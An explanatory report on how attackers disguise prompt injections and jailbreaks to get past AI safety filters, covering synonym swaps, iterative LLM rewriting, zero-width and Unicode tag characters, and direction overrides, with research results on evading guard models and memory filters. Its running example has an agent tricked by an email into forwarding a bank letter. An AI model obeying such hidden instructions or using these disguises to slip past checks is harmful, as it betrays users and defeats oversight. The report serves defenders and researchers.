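# Disguised text against AI agents: synonyms, invisible characters and the evasion of safety filters

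## What is a disguised attack, and how does it relate to jailbreaks and prompt injection?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. A chatbot's text goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, but an agent can also open a mailbox, run code or make a payment. To do that, it reads text from the user who sets the task and from whoever wrote the emails, web pages and documents it opens along the way. Some of these people write text to misdirect the agent, so companies that run agents use safety filters. A safety filter is any check that decides whether text may pass to or from the model, and it can be as simple as a list of banned words or as elaborate as a second language model.

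An attacker disguises a text by altering its wording, characters or layout to change how the filter classifies it while keeping the text's effect. The attacker might swap a word for a synonym, insert invisible characters, replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, or rearrange the text. If the disguise works, the agent takes the same meaning from the new version as from the original.

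The harm an attack does depends on what the model can do. The same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Practitioners worry a good deal about prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions), perhaps more than the recorded incidents justify. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put it at the top of its list of risks for the third year running. Based on recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clear-cut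 cases reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to check, since the community vote makes up 75 percent of the ranking, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026).

### One email and the places to check it

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks an agent to go through the morning's email and summarise anything about funding. One message from a stranger has a few ordinary lines about a grant, followed by a sentence asking the agent to forward the charity's latest bank letter to an outside address. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives a similar example, in which a model in an email client forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.

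The treasurer's request is innocent, and a filter can check it as user input. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to the surrounding software, here to open the inbox. The software runs the call and pastes the result, including the stranger's email, into the model's next prompt. A filter can then check the email as retrieved content. If the model follows the stranger's sentence, it produces another tool call, this time to send mail, and a filter can examine the recipient and the attachment before the software sends the email. Finally, the model writes a summary for the treasurer, which a filter can check as output.

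NIST defines an agent by this loop, in which software feeds the results of each action back to the model. Because of the loop, the user's own words may be a small part of what the model reads, and the older kind of filter covers too little. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) shows a basic guardrail with two checkpoints, one on the user's input and one on the model's output, which is enough to cover everything in a chatbot. In the charity's case, the request is honest and the summary may be too, so a filter at those two points could find nothing wrong while the agent sends out the bank letter by another route. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore list defences for the stages in between, including filtering at retrieval and human approval of tool calls.

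### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a keyword rule, in which software compares the text with a list of strings and blocks any match. Keyword rules are fast and predictable, but they are literal, so a rule against "funding" doesn't block "grant money". OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* recommends using string-checking alongside filters that assess meaning.

A guard model is a model trained only to classify text as safe or unsafe. Its developers train it on many labelled examples until it separates the two groups reasonably well. Guard models are often small, so checking every message takes little computation. Of those that Hackett and colleagues examined, Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two from the company ProtectAI have 184 million each, a tiny fraction of the size of the models they protect. The drawback is that a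 guard model separates safe from unsafe text only by a boundary learned from its training examples, so it can misclassify unusual text.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that an operator prompts to act as a safety filter. The operator describes in words what to look for, and the judge can use context, such as whether the treasurer ever asked for anything to go to an outside address. It costs more per message. NIST also warns that such detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

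The agent model's own training also acts as a check, without a separate filter. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some train them to give an operator's instructions more weight than a sentence in a web page. This check typically fails through mismatched generalization, in which, as NIST describes it, an input lies outside what the safety training covered but inside what the model learned to understand. For example, a model may have learned from ordinary training data to decode Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without being trained to refuse requests written in it.

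### What the machine receives

These checks all work on the stored text rather than the shapes a person sees on a screen. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, gives every character a number called a code point, so a computer stores the word "fund" as four numbers: U+0066, U+0075, U+006E and U+0064 (the digits are hexadecimal). A keyword rule looks for those four numbers in a row. If someone inserts a zero-width space (U+200B) between the u and the n, most screens still show "fund", but the stored text now has five numbers, and the rule finds no match unless someone has prepared it for this.

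Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, often pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "fund" is usually a single token. With the zero-width space in the middle, the word no longer matches that token, so the tokenizer uses smaller pieces, perhaps "fu", then one or more tokens for the invisible character, then "nd". Tokenizers differ in how they cut text, and a guard model and an agent model from different makers will often use different ones, so the two models can receive quite different token sequences from the same stored text.

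Whether a model still recognizes "fund" from the pieces depends on what it has learned. Large models often can, and Hackett and colleagues base their whole argument on the idea that a model able to interpret altered text can also carry out an instruction written in it. They suggest that some filters cope better than others partly because they use different tokenizers and were trained on different examples of unusual text.

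### Jailbreak, injection, disguise

A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce what its training or its operator's rules forbid. The attacker is usually the user. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in as the user, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, like the stranger's email. In the indirect case, the user is often the victim, as NIST notes. The treasurer, for example, did nothing wrong but loses the bank letter.

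Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The treasurer's request and the stranger's email end up in the same text, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat only the request as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison explains that he coined the term for this mixing of trusted and untrusted content. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command.

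"Disguise" refers only to how the text appears to the person or program checking it, while "jailbreak" describes what the attacker is after and "indirect" describes how the text gets in. Any of these attacks can be carried out with or without a disguise.

| Attack | Sent plainly | Sent in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user asks a chatbot outright for something its operator forbids | The user swaps the telling word for a synonym |
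| Direct prompt injection | A customer tells a shop's support agent to drop its guidelines and look up private records | The same order, with spaces between the letters of the key words |
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger's email asks the assistant, in ordinary sentences, to forward a bank letter | The same request in invisible characters under a harmless message |

If there is no filter at the retrieval stage, an attacker has little reason to disguise an attack, except to keep the user from noticing it. Real attacks can also combine several elements. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an indirect injection that arrives in a document planted for the agent to find, is hidden with Unicode characters, makes the model leak its hidden instructions and calls a tool that has more permissions than it needs. They therefore do not treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive categories.

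Published taxonomies differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. OWASP calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection and counts even accidents as injection. In its example, a company plants an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by asking a model to polish a résumé. SC Media describes OWASP's 2023 definition as narrow and close to jailbreaking, and the 2025 one as much broader. NIST classifies both jailbreaks and direct injection as "direct prompting attacks", which come from the user, but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. Microsoft's filter, Azure Prompt Shield, classifies direct attacks as jailbreaks and indirect ones as prompt injections. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has the broadest definition of a jailbreak. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry includes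 altering a model's weights, which need not involve a prompt.

Willison has long objected to blending jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) is titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", and in a comment on an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, Willison called it a misclassification to put jailbreaking under injection. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, the argument also arose in public when the researcher Riley Goodside presented a new attack that used invisible text and another participant questioned whether it was prompt injection at all. The answer depends on whose text it is and how it reaches the model, not on whether the text is visible.

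This disagreement over definitions can mislead buyers. ProtectAI says it did not train its second guard model, a prompt injection detector, to detect jailbreaks, so Hackett and colleagues left it out of their jailbreak tests. A buyer who follows OWASP's definition, which counts jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection, would expect the model to catch both.

MITRE lists *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* as a separate technique, but its jailbreak entry also includes obfuscation among the ways to jailbreak a model. NIST lists disguise under both direct attacks, where synonym swapping appears alongside ciphers and split words, and indirect attacks, where it is called "injection hiding". *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers, gives obfuscation and synonym substitution separate labels and allows one attack to have both. In this report, "disguise" covers all of these methods.

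### Three readers of one text

According to MITRE's entry on obfuscation, an attacker may want to hide a prompt from humans, the guardrails around a model, or other detection mechanisms. The agent model must still be able to interpret the prompt, or the attack fails. A human sees what the screen displays, while a filter processes code points or tokens from its own tokenizer. The agent model processes tokens from another tokenizer and has had far more training than the filter. Every disguise depends on some difference in how the human, the filter and the agent model interpret the text.

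Invisible instructions exploit the difference between what a person sees and what the model reads. The treasurer opens the stranger's email and sees three lines about a grant, but the stored text contains a fourth line in invisible characters. Trend Micro, a security company, describes Unicode tag characters as a common choice because they are easy to generate and preserve the original text. An attacker can get a similar effect without unusual characters by writing white text on a white background. The difference matters most when a person is the last check, because someone who approves an action after glancing at the email hasn't seen everything the agent read. A filter may also miss the hidden text, depending on whether it checks the stored characters or a cleaned-up version of them.

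Splitting a word leaves every letter visible but makes the word harder for a filter to recognize than for a person or a capable model. The treasurer can still read "f u n d i n g", odd as it looks, and a capable model will usually put the word back together. A keyword rule finds seven separate letters, and a guard model may get seven tokens that seldom occurred together in its training examples.

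With synonyms, all three readers receive the same ordinary characters. "Grant money" appears on the screen, in the stored text and in the tokens, and it means the same thing to the human and the agent. The weak point is the boundary the guard model learned between safe and unsafe text. If its unsafe examples contained "funding" but not "grant money", it can classify the new wording as safe even though the meaning hasn't changed. Removing strange characters doesn't help, because the text contains none.

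Willison describes research on how models tell whether text comes from the user, the operator or a document. The researchers slightly rewrote attack text so that it looked less like what a model expects from a given source. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although a person would say that the two versions mean the same. Whether a text keeps its meaning therefore depends on the reader, and an attacker who changes it to fool the filter may also stop it from working on the agent.

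### Measuring success

Because of that possibility, a single success rate is seldom enough. The bypass rate is the share of attacks that a filter misses when they are disguised, counting only attacks it catches when they are not. End-to-end success is the share of attacks that both pass the filter and make the agent do what the attacker wants. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags.

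These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A filter catches 80 of 100 attack emails in plain form and misses 20. After all 100 are disguised, it misses 20 of the 80 it had caught, and still misses the other 20. The bypass rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Many studies count differently. Hackett and colleagues, for instance, define success as the rate at which a filter labels the altered attacks harmless, whether or not it caught the originals. By that definition, the success rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. If the agent forwards the bank letter in only 10 of those 40 cases, end-to-end success is 10 of the original 100, or 10%.

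A low end-to-end success rate can be mistaken for evidence that a model is safe. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on 11 models and found that success rates were sometimes low because the model was unable to carry out the altered request. A more capable model could therefore be more vulnerable, because it is better at deciphering the same text. The researchers also found that an automated judge can score identical answers differently depending on how the experimenters describe the forbidden behaviour. Attacks on agents are slightly easier to assess, since a mail log shows whether the letter was sent.

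The other two measures need to be read alongside the false alarm rate, because a filter that flags every message has a bypass rate of zero and is useless. Even a modest false alarm rate adds up, because attacks are rare among ordinary mail. At 1%, a filter that checks 10,000 harmless messages and one attack raises about 100 false alarms, and somebody has to look through them to find the real one. The rate also doesn't measure every problem a defence can cause. Hong and colleagues found defences that made models worse at harmless tasks, and a defence that rewrites incoming text can garble the treasurer's summary without raising any alarm.

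## Why can a synonym change a filter's verdict when the meaning stays the same?

Many filters score each message and block it if the score reaches a threshold. A guard model learns to score from its training examples, so two words with the same meaning can score very differently, and an attacker can look for a wording that falls below the threshold.

Researchers worked on this problem before agents existed. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a definition that still serves. Let F be a classifier and X a text. An altered text X′ counts as a successful attack if

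F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest closeness that the researchers accept. With a safety filter, the attacker only cares about turning "block" into "pass". If s is the filter's score and t its threshold, the original has s(X) ≥ t, and the attacker looks for an X′ with

s(X′) < t and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

Changing more of the text makes it easier to meet the first condition and harder to meet the second. Jin and colleagues worked with texts such as film reviews and news stories, which nobody has to act on, so it was enough that a reader took the same meaning from both versions. An attack on an agent has to meet a third condition, that the agent does the same thing after reading X′ as it would after reading X.

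### A toy filter

Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total reaches 3.0. "Urgent" weighs 1.1, "business" 0.3, "funding" 1.6 and "approved" 0.9. The message "urgent business funding approved" scores 3.9, so the filter blocks it. If the sender replaces "funding" with "capital", which weighs 0.5, the score drops to 2.8 and the message passes.

The sender had to lower the score by a little more than 0.9, and this one swap lowered it by 1.1. A replacement for "urgent" would have to weigh less than 0.2 to get the message past the filter. Deleting "approved" leaves a score of exactly 3.0, which the filter still blocks, and "business" contributes too little to change the verdict. The verdict therefore depends on whether the sender writes "funding".

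In a real guard model, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so the score isn't a simple sum of weights. But an attacker who can see the score can measure a word's effect without knowing how the model computes the score. They can remove the word, run the text through again and see how far the score falls.

### Ranking words and replacing them

Three methods from 2019 and 2020 do this automatically: TextFooler (Jin and colleagues), PWWS (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*) and BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *BERT-ATTACK*). They targeted the text classifiers of the time, including versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. All three work in the same two stages.

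In the ranking stage, the program measures the influence of each word w as

I(w) = s(X) − s(X without w).

For the toy filter, this recovers the weights of 1.6 for "funding", 1.1 for "urgent", 0.9 for "approved" and 0.3 for "business". TextFooler deletes the word, while PWWS and BERT-Attack replace it with a blank. PWWS also finds the synonym that lowers the score most for each word, then ranks the words by that drop multiplied by a measure of the word's influence. This helps when an influential word has no useful synonym. If the best replacement for "urgent" were "pressing" at 1.0, the swap would lower the score by only 0.1, and the program would do better to start with another word.

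In the replacement stage, the program works down the list and swaps words until the label changes. The methods differ mainly in where they get candidate replacements. PWWS takes them from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. TextFooler takes words whose vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are close to the original word's, keeps those with the same part of speech, and then uses another model to compare the whole sentence before and after the swap. BERT-Attack uses BERT to generate words that fit the context. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible to BERT, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

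One classifier of the time, based on BERT, labelled 95.6% of a sample of Yelp reviews correctly. After BERT-Attack changed about 4% of the words, or about six words in an average 157-word review, the classifier got only 5.1% right.

These results don't carry over directly to the filters around an agent. The programs needed the classifier's numerical score after every trial, and BERT-Attack used 273 trials for an average Yelp review. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) note in *From Insight to Exploit* that modern language models often don't reveal such scores. An attacker who only learns "pass" or "block" can't rank the words this way, because removing one word seldom changes the verdict.

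The attacker could practise on a different classifier and hope that the altered text also fools the filter. Jin and colleagues tested this with film reviews that had fooled one model, and the other models still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly, compared with around 90% for ordinary reviews. Altered texts fooled other models more often in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with accuracy between 49% and 68%. Practising on the same filter is more reliable, and is possible when its maker offers it for download, as Meta and ProtectAI do. Hackett and colleagues have since used word-replacement methods against such guard models.

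### Filters that lean on a few words

The toy filter would be harder to evade if its score depended on more words. Suppose a longer message also scores 3.9, but from thirteen words that weigh 0.3 each. Ranking the words by influence no longer helps the attacker, because they all have the same weight. If a typical synonym lowers the score by 0.2, four swaps bring it to 3.1, which the filter still blocks, and a fifth brings it to 2.9, which gets through. In both messages, the attacker needs enough swaps to lower the score by more than 0.9, the margin by which it exceeds the filter's threshold.

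An attacker who has to swap five words instead of one also has five chances to spoil the message. If each swap has a 90% chance of keeping the meaning, and the chances are independent, all five keep it only about 59% of the time. Spreading the filter's weight over more words therefore makes the attack take more work and more likely to spoil its own message, though it doesn't make the filter safe.

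There is good evidence that the older classifiers were more like the four-word version. Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler, changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86% to 68%, compared with 11.5% when the words were chosen by ranking. On news items it fell from 94% to 81% with random choice and to 12.5% with ranking. Most of the damage came from finding the right words to replace rather than from the synonyms themselves.

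Ren and colleagues found something similar with longer film reviews. Replacing 22% of the words with random synonyms left one classifier's accuracy at 45%, while PWWS replaced under 4% and left it at 5.5%. PWWS was less effective on questions sorted into ten topics, where it changed between 25% and 35% of the words and the classifiers still got more than half right. The clues to a topic may be spread over more of the text, though the larger number of labels could also explain the difference. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness on long reviews to classifiers relying on only a few words, which isn't how people read.

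Current guard models have a version of the same problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's second guard model and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's Prompt Guard. Biswas set each model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then ran 339 other harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. ProtectAI's model flagged 46% of these, and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. The toy filter makes the same mistake. If an honest grant-maker writes "your urgent funding request is approved", the message scores 3.6 even if the other words have zero weight, so the filter blocks it before the charity sees it.

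Reliance on wording also lets attacks through. Biswas put harmlessly worded instructions inside ordinary documents. These are real injections, but the models gave them average scores of only 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompt Guard 2 responded mostly to how harmful the words were, while ProtectAI's model also responded to the surrounding text. It gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 when they were surrounded by 600 characters of coherent document, compared with 0.600 for the same length of neutral padding. An attacker may therefore be able to evade that model without synonyms by placing the instruction in an ordinary-looking email.

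### What counts as the same meaning

The condition Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε is only as accurate as the program that computes Sim. TextFooler uses a model that turns each sentence into a vector, and treats closeness between the vectors as closeness in meaning. This check makes the attack harder. When Jin and colleagues removed it, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, but the replacements got worse. In a sentence about animated faces that are "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check, which is poor but understandable, and with "diction" when it didn't.

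Even with the check, the program makes mistakes that no person would. In a sentence where a man "shows" ransom money to another, it replaced "shows" with "testify", because "show" and "testify" are synonyms in a different sense. It can also change a fact. Replacing "kid" with "girl" hardly matters in a film review, but it matters when the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first.

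Jin and colleagues had people label a sample of original and altered texts. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. People don't always agree on labels, so not every mismatch means that the attack changed the text's meaning. But some of the attacks counted as successful probably did change it, and in those cases the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

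An inexact synonym is more likely to ruin an instruction than a review. A reader can still tell that a review is hostile when one word is slightly wrong. But if an attacker's program replaces "forward" with "advance" in a request to forward a letter, the agent may not understand what to do, in which case the attack fails even though the filter passed it.

### Rewriting the whole message

A language model can avoid many of these mistakes by rewriting the whole message, changing its structure and tone as well as its words. Sultana and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both prompted to act as filters. An earlier method, which makes typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases regardless of what the filter reacts to, got past them about 1% of the time at most. So a stray synonym rarely changes a capable LLM judge's verdict. Its training data contains "capital" and "funding" in so many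 contexts that the verdict doesn't depend much on either word.

Rewriting with feedback worked far better. In the simpler of two versions, a language model rewrites the text, is told whether the filter passed it and whether it is still close enough to the original, and tries again if necessary, for up to eight rounds. The more elaborate version adds an analysis of why the filter blocked the text. Both versions need the filter's verdict but not its score. With GPT-4o as both attacker and filter, the simpler version got 25% of spam text messages through and the elaborate one 52%. With Llama-3-70B, the figures were 74% and 64%. Sultana and colleagues attacked only messages that the filter had caught in their original form, so the percentages are shares of those messages.

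On GPT-4o this cost between 1.5 and 7 cents per message, which is negligible for a fraudster who wants to get a single email to the charity's agent. Rewriting a million spam messages individually would cost between $15,000 and $70,000, which might be more than the spam earns. The spammer could instead send one successful rewrite to many people, until the filter's operator adds it to the examples of spam.

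The rewritten messages also lost some of their content. Sultana and colleagues read through the results and found that the model had often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Abusive comments had become milder, and some false news stories contained newly invented scenarios. Many of the spam messages from the simpler method with Llama-3-70B were short fragments of the originals, although the model that checked similarity still gave them high scores. These changes are a reason to doubt the 74%. A message without its link may hardly be spam any more, and a filter that lets it through has arguably made no mistake. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer can put the link back by hand, but the link may be part of what triggers the filter.

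The same doubt applies to how well the rewrites work on other filters. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful ones on classifiers that hadn't been used to create them, and 86% of the text messages rewritten with GPT-4o passed, much better than TextFooler's results on film reviews. The model may have found wording that disguises spam from filters in general, or it may have removed what made the messages spam.

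### When the rewritten attack still has to work

The difference is easier to tell with prompt injection, because the experimenter can give the rewritten text to a model and see whether the model follows the instruction. Biswas did this with 91 injections, 13 from each of seven kinds. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each one, keeping the instruction but making it read like ordinary document text. For each guard model, Biswas then kept the paraphrase with the lowest score.

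Rewriting the injections helped many more of them evade the filters. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 59% of the original injections and 99% of the rewritten ones, an increase of 39.6 percentage points (95% interval: 29.7 to 49.5). ProtectAI's model missed 65% of the originals and 87% of the rewritten ones, an increase of 22.0 points (interval: 14.3 to 30.8).

Biswas then gave the texts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked it to summarise the document. The original injections succeeded in 35 of the 91 cases (38.5%). The rewrites chosen to get past Prompt Guard 2 succeeded in 14 of 91 (15.4%), and those chosen to get past ProtectAI's model in 18 of 91 (19.8%). The milder wording that lowered the filter's score also made the model less likely to follow the instruction.

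| | Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | ProtectAI's second model |
|---|---|---|
| Originals that the guard model missed | 0.593 | 0.648 |
| Rewrites that it missed | 0.989 | 0.868 |
| Originals that worked on the target model | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Rewrites that worked on the target model | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Rewrites that it missed and that also worked | 0.154 (interval 0.088 to 0.231) | 0.165 (interval 0.088 to 0.242) |

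The last row shows end-to-end success, about one attack in six. For comparison, Biswas tested a larger set of 210 undisguised injections from the same source and found that 23% passed Prompt Guard 2 and also worked on the same small model, while 29% passed ProtectAI's guard model and worked. The sets aren't identical and the intervals overlap, so the gap may be partly chance, but there is no sign that rewriting every attack helped overall. The guard models already missed more than half of the originals, so the attacker made the attacks considerably less effective to get past a filter that often wouldn't have blocked them. An attacker who could see the filter's verdicts would do better to send the plain version first and rewrite only what was blocked.

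Biswas regards the result as a lower bound, since the test used a single rewriting model and only four attempts per attack. The test also simply took the paraphrase with the lowest score each time, while an attacker with a copy of the agent could look for one that both passes the filter and works. The effect of a better target model is less clear. It might understand a softly worded instruction more readily than a model with three billion parameters, or its developers might have trained it to ignore instructions in documents.

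The results behind the average also vary widely by kind of attack. All 13 orders to write the answer with emoji worked in their original form, and 9 still got past ProtectAI's model and worked after rewriting. Biswas calls this the most dangerous category, but only in the sense that it succeeds most often, since a summary full of emoji does little damage. Of the 13 scam attacks, which try to get a fraudulent offer into the summary, 8 worked in their original form. After rewriting, 3 got past ProtectAI's model and worked, and 5 got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked. With 13 attacks in each category, these counts are only a rough guide.

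### Filters that compare meanings

If synonyms fool filters because filters react to words, one obvious remedy is to compare meanings instead. Some agents already do this when they search notes from earlier sessions or a collection of documents. The software turns each entry and the user's question into embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker who gets an entry into the agent's memory can therefore have it retrieved whenever someone asks about its subject.

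*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a filter that checks entries before the agent stores them. It flags an entry whose embedding is unusually close to the questions users have asked, because the agent won't retrieve a planted entry unless it is close to those questions. If the attacker gradually moves the embedding away from the questions to avoid the filter, the agent becomes less likely to retrieve the entry. Gowda proves this for smooth changes to the embedding when the filter scores an entry by its closest question, and proves a weaker version for the combined score the filter uses in practice.

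But an attacker changes words, which moves the embedding in jumps. If each synonym swap moves it by at most a small distance ε_syn, then r swaps move it by at most r × ε_syn. Gowda shows that the filter's score and the closeness that decides retrieval can each change by no more than this amount. In the tests, ε_syn was about 0.004 and the attacker made between 3.8 and 5.1 swaps per entry on average, so the limit was about 0.02.

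Gowda calls this a loophole, because the attacker can reword an entry with almost no effect on retrieval. But the limited effect of synonyms also protects the filter, because they only help the attacker with entries that are already near the threshold. Suppose the filter flags anything above 0.50. An entry that scores 0.51 can drop to 0.49 after five swaps and get through, while the agent still retrieves it. An entry that scores 0.60 can't fall below 0.58, whichever synonyms the attacker picks.

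Gowda's measurements give conflicting results on how common such entries are. In one test against three published attacks on agent memory, 80% to 100% of the reworded entries evaded the filter, with no loss in retrieval. In another, the filter caught all the reworded entries from AgentPoison, 80% of those from MINJA and none from InjecMEM. The filter's calibration differed for at least one of the attacks, which may explain part of the conflict.

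To catch synonym swaps that the first check missed, Gowda added a second check based on spelling. It counts short runs of characters in an entry and compares the counts with those of ordinary entries. "Funding" contains "fun", "und" and "ndi", while "capital" contains none of these, so a swap that hardly moves the embedding still changes the counts. The combined filter flags an entry if either check does. It caught 40% of the reworded InjecMEM entries, up from none, and 60% of the original ones, up from 20%. It made no difference for reworded MINJA entries.

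The practical value of that gain is uncertain. When Gowda tested the attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini and could call tools, neither InjecMEM nor MINJA caused any harmful actions in 50 queries. AgentPoison caused them in 48% of queries. But the filter caught AgentPoison's entries, reworded or not, when Gowda calibrated the filter with the trigger phrase that the attack relies on. Defenders usually can't count on knowing that phrase.

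A filter can also compare a message with known attacks. GuardrailAgent (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) first searches a library of about 2,400 known jailbreaks for similar prompts. If it finds no close match, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. GuardrailAgent also checks the target model's answer.

Chang and colleagues tested whether synonyms could defeat the matching step. They had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly swap words in each of 1,440 jailbreak prompts to try to make it no longer resemble anything in the library. This succeeded for 232 prompts, or 16.1%. Most prompts still matched, roughly as one would expect from Gowda's bound, since synonyms don't take a text far from its original meaning. Of the 232 prompts, only 48 (3.3% of all prompts) also got past the comparison with known strategies, and 20 (1.4%) produced a successful jailbreak.

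Without rewording, 6.9% of the prompts passed the input checks and 4.9% succeeded, so the disguise left the attacker worse off. Chang and colleagues suggest that moving a prompt away from known jailbreaks may also remove some of what makes it work, much as Biswas found with injections. However, the test somewhat favoured the defence, because the rewording program targeted only the matching step and stopped once the prompt passed it. An attacker who could also see the second check's verdict could have kept rewriting until the prompt passed both.

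## How can characters that nobody sees change what a machine reads?

A synonym changes the words on the screen, so the charity's treasurer could notice that a message about "funding" now says "capital". Invisible characters change only the stored text, so an attacker doesn't have to find a rewording that keeps the meaning, a requirement that weakened many of the synonym attacks. But the characters have to reach their target intact, and if the target is an agent, it still has to understand the attacker's meaning from the text it receives.

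### Why Unicode has characters that show nothing

Unicode covers most of the world's writing systems, and some of them need layout instructions as well as letters. Thai and Khmer writers don't put visible spaces between words, so a zero-width space (U+200B) marks where software may start a new line. Persian letters join up, and a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two adjacent letters from joining. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) signals that characters should connect more closely, and it also combines several emoji into one. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the standard, advises developers of search and spell-checking software to ignore the joiner and non-joiner when comparing words, except in some scripts, especially Indian ones, where these characters can affect spelling.

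Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Software usually works out the order of mixed text, and a writer can add an invisible control where it gets the order wrong. The controls also work on English and numbers. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues stored the words "Send money to account", then a right-to-left override (U+202E), then the digits 4321. The screen shows account 1234, but a translation program produced a French sentence about account 4321. In the same way, an agent that makes payments could send money to account 4321 after a person checked the screen and approved account 1234.

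Variation selectors set the form of the character before them. One turns a plain check mark into a coloured emoji, and others select a specific form of a Chinese character. The Unicode Consortium keeps lists of the valid pairs of visible character and selector. A selector after an ordinary letter changes nothing on the screen.

The Unicode Consortium introduced tag characters, an invisible copy of the ordinary keyboard characters, so that writers could label the language of a passage inside the text. This turned out to be complicated and unnecessary, so the consortium deprecated them in version 5.1 of the standard. It reversed that decision for most of them in version 8.0, and in version 9.0 it began using them to spell out the names of certain flags.

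The flag of Wales looks like a single emoji, but the stored text has seven code points: a black flag (U+1F3F4), five tag characters that spell "gbwls" (for Great Britain, Wales), and a cancel tag (U+E007F) that marks the end. This order of visible emoji, tags and terminator follows the pattern in a proposal to the Unicode Consortium. A phone that supports the sequence draws the Welsh dragon. One that doesn't shows a plain black flag, because software should display unsupported tag characters as nothing at all, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters*. That rule spares readers a row of meaningless boxes after the flag, but it also lets an attacker put tag characters almost anywhere without anybody seeing them.

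How invisible tag characters are depends on the software. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links to a file with the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets. The author's browser showed only the brackets, but several commenters saw accented letters and symbols between them because their software had misidentified the file's encoding.

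### A hidden message, a split word, or noise

Invisible characters can do three quite different jobs for an attacker, and people often confuse them because the characters may be the same.

An attacker can use invisible characters to carry a hidden message, such as the fourth line in the stranger's email to the charity. This works only if the agent can read those characters.

An attacker can also split a visible word with an invisible character to hide the word from a filter, as with the zero-width space in "fund". The character carries no message, and if the target is a person, it doesn't matter whether a language model can understand the result.

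Finally, invisible characters can be noise. They spell nothing and needn't be inside a word, but a model still processes them, and an attacker can use them to change how it responds to the visible text.

Microsoft built a detection rule to find hidden instructions to AI assistants in email, but in February 2026 it began to pick up a phishing campaign that used tag characters to split words instead. A defender who treats every tag character as an attack on an agent would therefore sometimes mistake the target. Likewise, if a model fails to read hidden messages in a test, its filter may still miss split words.

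The categories overlap somewhat. An invisible character inside a word is also noise to the model, and a long hidden message could disturb a model that fails to decode it. It still helps to ask what the attacker needs the model to do.

### "Funding" with one tag space inside

Microsoft found a tag space (U+E0020) between the n and the d of "funding" in these phishing emails. Most software stores text as UTF-8, which encodes each code point as one to four bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). An ordinary English letter takes one byte and a tag character takes four.

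| | Ordinary "funding" | "Funding" with a tag space inside |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | funding | funding |
| Code points | 7 | 8 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 7 | 11 |
| The bytes, in decimal | 102 117 110 100 105 110 103 | 102 117 110 243 160 128 160 100 105 110 103 |
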